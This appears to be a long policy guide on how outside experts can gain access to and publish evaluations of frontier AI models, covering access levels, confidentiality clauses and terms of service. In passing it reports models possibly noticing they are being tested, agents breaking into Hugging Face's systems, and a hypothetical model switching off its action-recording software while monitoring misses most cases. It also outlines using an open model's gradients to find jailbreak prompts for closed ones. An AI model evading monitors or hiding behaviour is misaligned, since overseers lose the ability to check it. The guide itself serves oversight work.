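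Hidden reasoning text can show whether a model failed at a task, held back or noticed that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception because it noticed it was being tested. However, a model may not write down everything it computes. In Anthropic's workspace experiments, "spider" appeared in Claude's activations although Claude never wrote the word. A dangerous plan in the reasoning text is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. It is weaker still if experts see only a summary, because the summary may have left the plan out.

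Some companies will share log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token. An expert can use them to calculate the probability of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token_i | prompt, earlier tokens)

An answer with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in a hundred thousand samples, but an expert can calculate its probability after a single pass by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result covers only that exact wording, so the expert would have to repeat the calculation for each paraphrase. Companies have a reason to hesitate to share log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

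White-box access adds activations, which an expert can read and alter to test a proposed mechanism, and gradients, which measure how the output would change if each number in the input or the model changed slightly. A program can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that cause failures. An expert can do all of this without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. It allows every technique they list for full white-box access except copying the weights.

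Experts should name the operations they need, because the usual labels for access are ambiguous. Both papers use "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, but Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, while Casper and colleagues' table allows fine-tuning only at higher levels of access. A company could therefore honestly promise grey-box access and still refuse an operation the expert needs.

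Even with complete access to the weights, an expert could not learn from them what the company trained the model on or what its own tests found. For that, the expert needs the company's records, and often staff who can explain them. Charnock and colleagues divide the useful records into training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safeguards, and distinguish three levels of disclosure for each. At the lowest level for internal tests, evaluators get little more than the company's word. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement put OpenAI on record, but METR could not work out from it what the internal tests had found. At the highest level, evaluators receive full reports and transcripts, though these include only what someone wrote down and kept.

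A dispute in September 2026 shows why experts may need such records. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When they learned that OpenAI was working on a related problem with a similar approach, Buckmaster asked whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to his statement, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer when he asked again about training. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied accessing the pair's data or using their ideas. The published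 proof cannot show whether the sessions were used, because two teams can reach similar ideas separately. Asking the model would not help either, since it cannot reliably recall its training data. An expert would need the company's records of which conversations went into training, and when.

### A table for drafting the request

| Claim | Minimum access | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
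| The model achieves a certain benchmark score | Programming interface, with the exact version, settings and scoring method | Whether the test questions were in the training data |
| The product refuses a certain share of dangerous requests | Programming interface to the product with its filters on | How it responds to kinds of prompt that nobody tried |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Filters off, a helpful-only version, fine-tuning and enough time | Whether a better method would bring the ability out |
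| A certain internal mechanism produces an answer | Reading and altering activations | Whether the same mechanism works on other inputs |
| The company does not train on customers' conversations | Training-data records and the staff who keep them | Whether the records are complete |
| AI leads a certain share of the company's research | Project records, interviews and a sample the expert chooses | Where to draw the line between leading and helping |
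| A mathematical proof is correct | The proof | Whether it proves the statement the company announced |
| The model found the proof without human help | The original prompts and logs, and preferably the model | What people did before the logs begin |

Charnock and colleagues propose three packages instead. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. They believe these correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains but does not spell out. The packages would help a regulator compare evaluations, but they are less useful for drafting an access request, because a claim may need much of one kind of access and none of another. To check a statement about training data, for example, an expert needs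 detailed records but no access to the weights, and a company would have good reason to refuse a request for both.

### Proofs from a model nobody outside can use

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.

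Mathematicians can check a proof without the model that wrote it, and they soon found mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results also have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is concerned about those without a Lean version.

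A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so someone still has to check that it is the right statement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who needed only the published files to find that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

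In later cases, outside experts could check a proof without having to understand it. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. Five outside physicists convened by the company confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and published about a million lines of it. But the 1,147-page written proof was still secret in mid-November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, and the physicists did not claim to understand it fully. The same month, Alpöge, working with Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean code as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that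 independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof-checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid.

Outsiders can also check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that experts read a paper of nearly 250 pages on earlier results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without proper citation. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. The experts could identify the uncited ideas from the published literature, but they would have needed the model's training data and logs to find out whether it had learned the ideas from those publications or arrived at them independently.

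OpenAI's account of how it produced the 722 manuscripts is much harder to check. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. A finished proof looks the same whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its hundredth. OpenAI acknowledged some exceptions to its usual procedure, and people edited one of the best-known papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

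A week before the release, a group of nine mathematicians had set out what such an account should contain. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also asks them to explain how they chose the problems and how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI published the total number of problems, an average computing time, and summaries of the reasoning for ten of the 372 families. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model.

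The model's success rate can't be calculated by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9 per cent, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release is weaker evidence of how the model would do on problems that other people choose, since the model could have favoured questions it was able to answer.

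Releasing the model would let other people try the same problems and count how often it succeeds. By then, however, the proofs would be online, where a model could look them up or a newer version could have trained on them. A fair repeat of the test would need the original version without internet access, and only the logs could show what happened the first time.

OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on AGMAI's advice for the release. That advice concerned how to publish, and the group has not endorsed the findings. Hairer (2026), a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits their public statements. These terms make them credible critics of the company, and their recommendations do ask companies to stop testing advanced mathematics on models that the scientific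 community cannot use, but the terms do not give them access to the prompts.

### How much of its own research AI leads

When a company makes claims about its internal work, outsiders have no proof to read. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same article attributes 4.5 per cent of all public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Outsiders can try to reproduce the GitHub figure from public data, at least for commits that carry the tool's label, but the 80 per cent figure is based on code that only Anthropic can see.

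With its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic makes a more ambitious claim, about how much of its AI research Claude leads. Software can record who wrote a line of code, but deciding who led a project takes judgement. Anthropic used its own models to make these judgements from internal records, so an outside expert would have to check both the models and the records they used.

Even a fairly accurate rating model can produce a misleading index. Suppose Claude leads 10 per cent of projects, and the rating model correctly labels nine in ten of these but also labels one in ten of the others as led by Claude. The index would then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 per cent, almost double the true figure. The trend would be more reliable than the level as long as the model's error rates stayed the same. But if Anthropic switched to a newer rating model partway through, the index could rise even if who leads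 the research had not changed.

To test the index, an expert should ask for the definition of "leads", a complete list of projects and permission to draw a random sample from it. People who have not seen the model's ratings could then rate the sample from the same records and interview the staff who did the work. If the company chooses the sample, the expert can check the model's ratings in that sample but not the total. None of this requires access to Claude's weights, and an expert could do it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates.

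### When the company chooses the examiners

If a model is on general sale, anyone can test the product without the company's permission. Under a restricted release, even black-box access requires the company's approval. OpenAI has restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon have also had restricted releases. Such restrictions can be justified, since a model that finds security flaws is useful to attackers. But the company then chooses the examiners, and experts it turns down cannot test whether the examiners' findings hold. Customers who depend on the model for their work also have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

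Government institutes and specialist evaluators can get access before release, but often only briefly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually apply existing methods but rarely have time to design new ones or repeat tests that failed. When a government institute finds no danger in a week, the result is useful, but it shows only that the institute's existing tests did not reveal one.

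The company may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation. An expert should ask the company to identify the version it releases, and should also reserve a day or two to repeat the most important tests on that version.

### Studying an open-weight model instead

Experts who cannot look inside a closed model can download an open-weight one and examine it as thoroughly as they like. Its value as a substitute depends partly on how far open models lag behind. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, a gap of 8 points on its index of overall ability. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4,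 but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private benchmarks that developers cannot prepare for. If the same applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. The comparison also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's manuscripts, so open models are probably further behind the best existing models than behind the best ones on sale.

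Methods that work on one language model, such as techniques for reading activations, will often work on another, and experiments on an open model can prove that a certain fault is possible in a system of that kind. Numerical results such as refusal rates transfer poorly because they depend on the company's own training and filters, which the open model does not share. The open model's weights also contain no information about another company's training data or research, and the model may lack abilities that appear only in the strongest models. When Nanda's team could not reproduce some of Anthropic's results on Qwen, they could not tell whether the weaker model was the cause.

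An open model is most useful as a substitute for a closed one when it produces a prediction that an expert can test on the closed model. Casper and colleagues include one such technique among those that need only black-box access. The expert uses the open model's gradients to find prompts that get past its safeguards, then tries the same prompts on the closed model. If they work, the expert has found a real weakness in the closed model without seeing inside it. If they fail, the closed model may be safer, or it may just have different weaknesses.

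## Reading the confidentiality agreement clause by clause

A frontier AI company usually asks outside experts to sign a confidentiality agreement before it shows them anything its customers cannot see. Experts can ask for changes to the draft, so they should know which clauses protect real secrets and which could keep a finding from the public.

The appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces three passages from the company's agreements with people who test its models before release. Two call the expert "Supplier", while the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so the passages probably come from different contracts. An expert who signed one did not necessarily get the protections in another.

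### What counts as confidential

OpenAI's supplier contract defines three kinds of information as confidential: anything about the company and its technology that the expert learns through the work, whatever the expert produces, and the terms of the agreement. The duty of confidentiality does not cover information that is already public, that the expert can show they already had, or that they received from someone who was free to share it.

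Companies have good reason to define confidential information broadly, because they can't list in advance everything an expert might come across on an internal server. An expert who overhears plans for the next model should keep quiet about them even if nobody marked them secret. But the same definition covers facts that the public has a strong interest in knowing. If an expert learns that a model deleted its own logs during a test, the contract protects that fact as information about the company's technology, just as it protects a training method.

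The restrictions are tighter for models that OpenAI has not released. Everything such a model writes is confidential, and so is any work the expert creates by using it. These restrictions cover individual versions of a model that the public cannot use on the proposed date of publication. Evaluators often receive several versions. METR, for example, got an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later one was final. If an expert found a serious fault only in an early version, the contract, read literally, would keep the finding secret after the product went on sale, even if the company had fixed the fault by then.

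Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation may see what the model writes. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, since people could work out by elimination which models they do have access to. These precautions make companies more willing to share secrets, but they also mean that outsiders often don't know which evaluations are under way, so they can't notice when one goes unpublished.

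Companies worry most about evaluators who work inside their offices and might later take what they know to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two measures under discussion in October 2026. Employees would watch the evaluators as they worked, and no evaluator could work inside two companies at the same time. Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but staff may speak less frankly while a colleague is observing, and an evaluator confined to one company cannot compare how two companies handle the same danger.

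### How long the duty lasts

In the passage that uses "Receiving Party", the expert's duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but the expert must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. The passages from the supplier contract contain no time limit.

A two-year confidentiality term is reasonable for a business plan, but that is a long time to withhold a warning about a model. METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. An evaluator who had to wait two years could not report a fault in GPT-5 until August 2027, when few people would still be deciding whether to rely on it.

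The exception for trade secrets could extend the wait indefinitely. A company might argue that even a bad test result is a trade secret, because competitors could use it in their advertising. A court might well disagree, but an expert who can't afford lawyers may not want to risk a lawsuit.

### Review or approval

Publication review lets a company read a report before release and ask for confidential details to be removed, while publication approval lets it block all or part of the report. OpenAI's supplier contract requires approval. The expert may use the work for research and academic publications only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without written permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

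OpenAI says it checks reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such checks. However, the published clause sets no deadline for a reply, does not limit the grounds for refusal and does not require OpenAI to give reasons. A company with these rights could block an unwelcome report by never replying. Accuracy checks can catch mistakes such as a misread log, but they are riskier when the two sides disagree about, say, whether a model cheated or misunderstood the task, because the company could call the expert's interpretation a factual error.

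METR has told its readers more than most evaluators about such terms, and they have changed over time.

| METR's work | OpenAI's or Anthropic's right over the text | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Review and approval | That OpenAI had to approve the report, and later what kinds of material METR removed |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approval | That OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions |
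| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Removal of any non-public information | The scope and main terms, and whether important information was missing |
| Assessments of Anthropic, from October 2026 | Removal of information in listed categories | The nature of each removal, and whether METR thought it justified |

METR's GPT-5 report stated in a "Note on independence" that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. When asked in an online discussion what was missing from the report, Lucas Sato of METR listed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to the company. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

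METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol open with identical notes. METR worked under "a standard NDA", and "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". In a footnote to the later report, METR (2026) adds that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

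The footnotes to the two reports are almost the same. In November, METR could freely publish the parts that relied only on access that had since become public. In June, the condition applied to information instead of access, which seems slightly more generous because a company can make a fact public without giving everyone access to the model behind it.

An informal understanding may work well for years, but it depends on the people involved. If OpenAI's lawyers changed, or METR found something that threatened a major product launch, the company could still use its rights under the written contract.

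METR obtained better terms when it investigated a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but kept the right to remove any other non-public information. For example, METR's private report contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. On the first page, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes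 it.

METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It acknowledges that some of its decisions about drafting and removals were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to trust it. But this shows that a company can influence how a report reads without forbidding any sentence, so a better clause on removals would solve only part of the problem.

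A company can also keep a subject out of a report by leaving it out of the evaluator's assignment. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week, the only period that Fortune (2026) mentions. OpenAI's own investigation of the incident and its plans to prevent another were out of scope. Such limits can be sensible for a team of three with six days, but faults can also occur outside the agreed dates, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that agreements include a way to ask for more access during a review. OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave them more complete data when they pointed out gaps, though METR does not describe this as a right it had secured in advance.

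In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed within days. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If OpenAI's new contracts match that statement, they are less restrictive than the supplier contract it published a year earlier.

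On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its own risk assessments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove information only in narrow categories, including customer data, communications protected by legal privilege and details of model architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports the same three categories.

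Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. Evaluators at the top two levels can publish without Anthropic's approval, and METR is the only one at the highest. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, need permission. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. That is understandable for a first project, but it gives the weakest right to publish to the least established evaluators, who are least able to risk a dispute. Because "independent evaluators" can refer to any of these groups, readers need to know which terms applied to a particular report.

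OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

### Keeping the agreement itself secret

OpenAI's supplier contract makes its own terms confidential. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this, since the terms may reveal an unannounced product or show other evaluators what they could demand. But readers can't take a conflict of interest into account if they don't know about it. Readers didn't know about one involving FrontierMath, a collection of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024.

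FrontierMath seemed to be an independent test, and AI models scored below 2 per cent on it. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25 per cent in a demonstration (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to a LessWrong post cited by The Decoder, more than sixty mathematicians had worked on the problems without knowing that OpenAI was involved. They had signed confidentiality agreements of their own, which covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

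Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in January 2025. Replying to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that its contract had limited what it could disclose, and that it should have insisted on being open with the contributors. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the limits more exactly. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract had never prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch had told some of them, but not systematically.

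The contract therefore explains why the public did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why so many contributors didn't know that any AI company was involved. The result was favourable, but the secrecy hid a fact that people needed to interpret it. A high score is less impressive on a test that the company commissioned and could study beforehand.

### Who owns the data

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned for FrontierMath. It has the questions and solutions for all but fifty, for which Epoch planned to share only the questions. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or solutions with anyone else.

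A client usually owns the work it pays for, and keeping the problems private helps keep models from learning the answers from the web. But access to the problems gave OpenAI a chance to prepare that its competitors didn't have, whether or not OpenAI used it. The set of fifty problems reduces this advantage, though OpenAI could in principle pay mathematicians to solve those too. Because Epoch can't freely share the questions, other researchers can't easily check whether a problem is faulty or a model's answer was graded correctly.

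An expert who tests a model may not own the results. Under OpenAI's supplier contract, the expert either keeps the right to use the work in research or receives a licence from OpenAI to do so, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work in at least some cases. The work product is also confidential, so an expert could write and run a test without being free to show anyone the recorded result.

A company has good reasons to control notes that contain its secrets, but if it also takes the results, the expert may be unable to defend a finding that the company later disputes. Experts should ask to keep ownership of any tests they bring and to have a complete copy of the results kept in secure storage that neither side can alter.

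### Promises not to criticise the company

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone from criticising a company, even if what they say is true and already public. It can help two sides end a personal dispute, especially if both make the same promise. It gives trade secrets no protection beyond what a confidentiality clause already provides.

The best-known example in AI involved OpenAI's former employees. On 17 May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a report by Vox, which had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (the share in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

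Six days after Willison's post, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC, it also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard exit documents. It released former employees from their existing promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. This exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees rather than all of them.

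Senior executives had said they did not know about the equity terms, but Gizmodo reported that Altman's signature was on some of the documents containing them. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. The threat alone could still have kept people silent, and nobody can count the criticisms that former employees withheld.

These agreements bound only employees, but they matter to outside experts too, because former employees are among the few people who can tell an investigator what a company left out of its files. The contract passages that OpenAI published in 2025 contain no promise not to criticise the company. An expert who finds such a promise in a draft should ask the company to delete it, since the company can rely on the confidentiality clause to protect its secrets.

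Evaluators sometimes restrict their own comments. METR tells its staff to base remarks about AI companies only on public information. They may compare published test results, for example, but outside official communications they should not say that a company has nothing close to a certain capability. Such a remark could give away a secret, since the speaker may have seen unreleased models. The rule is sensible, but it means that some of the best-informed people in the field speak less freely than people who know much less.

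### Payment and future access

Evaluations can be expensive, and evaluators who refuse all payment need another source of income. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, but some decline. The company says that payment never depends on the results.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide free access and computing credits. METR used about $400,000 in credits in the Hugging Face investigation. The credits funded experiments, not salaries, so they give METR less reason to please OpenAI than a fee would. But some of METR's work would still be harder without them.

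In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also had a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. That seems right, because the fee for one evaluation may be small compared with the value of a business partnership. A promise that the fee won't depend on the result does little to remove this larger conflict of interest.

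The prospect of future access can influence even an unpaid evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to later models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies. An agreement can reduce this pressure if it guarantees access for a fixed period and lets the company end it early only for a security breach.

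Experts should read the clauses on payment, scope and publication together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits that companies described as external, even though they chose and paid the assessors, decided what the audits covered and could sometimes veto unfavourable results. An expert might have a good reason to accept any one of these terms, but a company that insists on all of them has almost as much control over the audit as it would over an internal one.

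### Breach, regulators and urgent dangers

If an expert breaks a confidentiality agreement, the company can usually ask a court to forbid further disclosure and award damages. It can also end the expert's access. A company needs some way to act quickly, since no payment can make a published secret confidential again. But an expert who might owe millions for misjudging what counts as confidential will probably leave out harmless details as well. An agreement can protect both sides by limiting damages for honest mistakes while keeping full liability for deliberate leaks.

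OpenAI's "Receiving Party" passage allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. The expert must try to limit what they disclose, ask for confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The exception probably doesn't cover an expert who contacts a regulator on their own initiative, because no law requires them to. Whistleblower laws would override the contract in some places, but experts should not have to rely on that.

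None of the published passages allows an expert to warn anyone outside the company about an urgent danger. Suppose an expert finds that a model can shut down a common type of hospital generator over the internet, and the company intends to release the model in three days anyway. A public warning could tell attackers what to try, but a confidential warning to a government cybersecurity agency might prevent harm without that risk. An agreement should therefore name an authority that the expert can contact at any time without the company's permission. The expert could agree to inform the company at the same time so that it can respond.

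### Rewriting an approval clause

An expert can turn an open-ended approval clause into a limited right of review. The original might require the evaluator to submit every report for written approval before publication. A replacement could read as follows:

> The Evaluator may publish its methods, results and conclusions, including results from unreleased versions of the model. The Evaluator will send the Company a draft 30 days before publication. During that time, the Company may require the Evaluator to remove passages that reveal (a) weights or model architecture, (b) training methods, (c) personal or customer data, (d) legally privileged communications, or (e) details that would help someone defeat a security measure. The Company must identify each passage and the category that applies. It may comment on the rest of the draft but may not require changes to it. If the Company does not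 reply within 30 days, the Evaluator may publish the draft. The Evaluator may state what kind of information the Company removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. This clause overrides any other restriction on confidential information in this agreement.

The last sentence is essential because without it, the company could give up its right to approve reports and still block one by citing a broad definition of confidential information elsewhere in the contract.

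Suppose an evaluator gives an unreleased model 200 simulated office tasks. In twelve of them, the model switches off the software that records its actions, and the company's monitoring system misses nine of the twelve. The evaluator's draft report explains how the monitoring system works and concludes that the company should not rely on it. The company thinks the tasks were unrealistic. Three weeks later, it releases a corrected version of the model.

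| Part of the report | Under the approval clause | Under the 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| The model switched off the recording software in 12 of 200 tasks | The company can block it indefinitely | Published |
| The monitoring system missed nine of the twelve cases | The company can block it indefinitely | Published |
| How the monitoring system works | The company can block it indefinitely | The company can have it removed as a security detail |
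| The company's objection to the tasks | A possible reason to refuse approval | A comment that the evaluator can answer in the report |
| The fact that something is missing | Confidential if the company says so | Published, with the evaluator's view of whether it matters |

Under the approval clause, the public might read only that outside experts had tested the model before release. That would be true, but the evaluator could not correct the impression it gave. Releasing the model wouldn't change this under a definition like OpenAI's, because the finding concerns the earlier version and the public would receive the corrected one. Under the 30-day review, readers would learn about both failures and would know that the company had removed a description of its monitoring system.

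The company could still misuse the list. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. If the training method had caused the model to switch off the software, the company could remove that explanation under category (b). The evaluator could tell readers that the removal mattered, but readers would not learn why the model switched off the software. The agreement could let a neutral expert who has signed the same confidentiality terms decide whether the list covers a disputed passage.

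A thirty-day review may also be too long. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. A company that used all thirty days after an evaluation like that could release the model before the public saw the findings. An expert who tests a model shortly before launch should ask for a shorter review of the main results, even if the full report takes longer.

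Some companies would respond to the new clause by sharing less, so the evaluator could be free to publish but have less to report. Stricter terms may be worth accepting to see something that no outsider has examined. But companies do not always insist on approval in exchange for deep access. Anthropic's reported agreement with METR combines near-employee access with a short list of permitted removals.

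### How few agreements anyone can read

None of the agreements described here between a company and an outside evaluator is fully public. OpenAI has published three passages. METR and Epoch have described some of the terms they accepted. The press has reported parts of other agreements, including a contract that Reuters saw but did not name. Under that contract, evaluators needed the company's consent to publish confidential information.

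So little is public that outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's three published passages are typical, even of OpenAI's own agreements. METR calls its agreement with the company "standard", but readers cannot compare it with the published wording. Outsiders also cannot work out how often companies refuse approval. If no evaluator complains of a refusal, there may have been none, or the agreement may forbid evaluators to mention it. The published terms may also be unusually favourable to evaluators, because a company has more reason to announce giving up a veto than keeping one.

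Experts can describe the terms of their confidentiality agreements without revealing any technical secrets. METR asked readers to consider its terms when judging its reports, and in August 2026 it had OpenAI's permission from the outset to describe them. Other experts can ask for the same permission before they sign, preferably with the right to quote the publication clause word for word.

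## Testing a model without the company's agreement

Outside experts who have no invitation, or who turn down a confidentiality agreement, can still test any model sold to the public. This black-box access is not enough to study the model's internal workings, but the experts choose the question, produce the data and decide what to publish. However, they are bound by the company's terms of service, a contract that everyone accepts when opening an account.

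### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to individual users of ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's terms still carried their 2025 date on 21 October 2026, according to *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

| | OpenAI, effective 1 January 2026 | Anthropic, effective 8 October 2025 |
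|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, including attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its models | Forbidden |
| Automated queries | No automatic extraction of data or answers | No bots or scripts, except through the programming interface or with permission |
| Getting past safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Publishing results | Not on the list of banned uses, but users must follow a separate publication policy | Not on the list of banned uses, but see the clause on "reputational harms" below |
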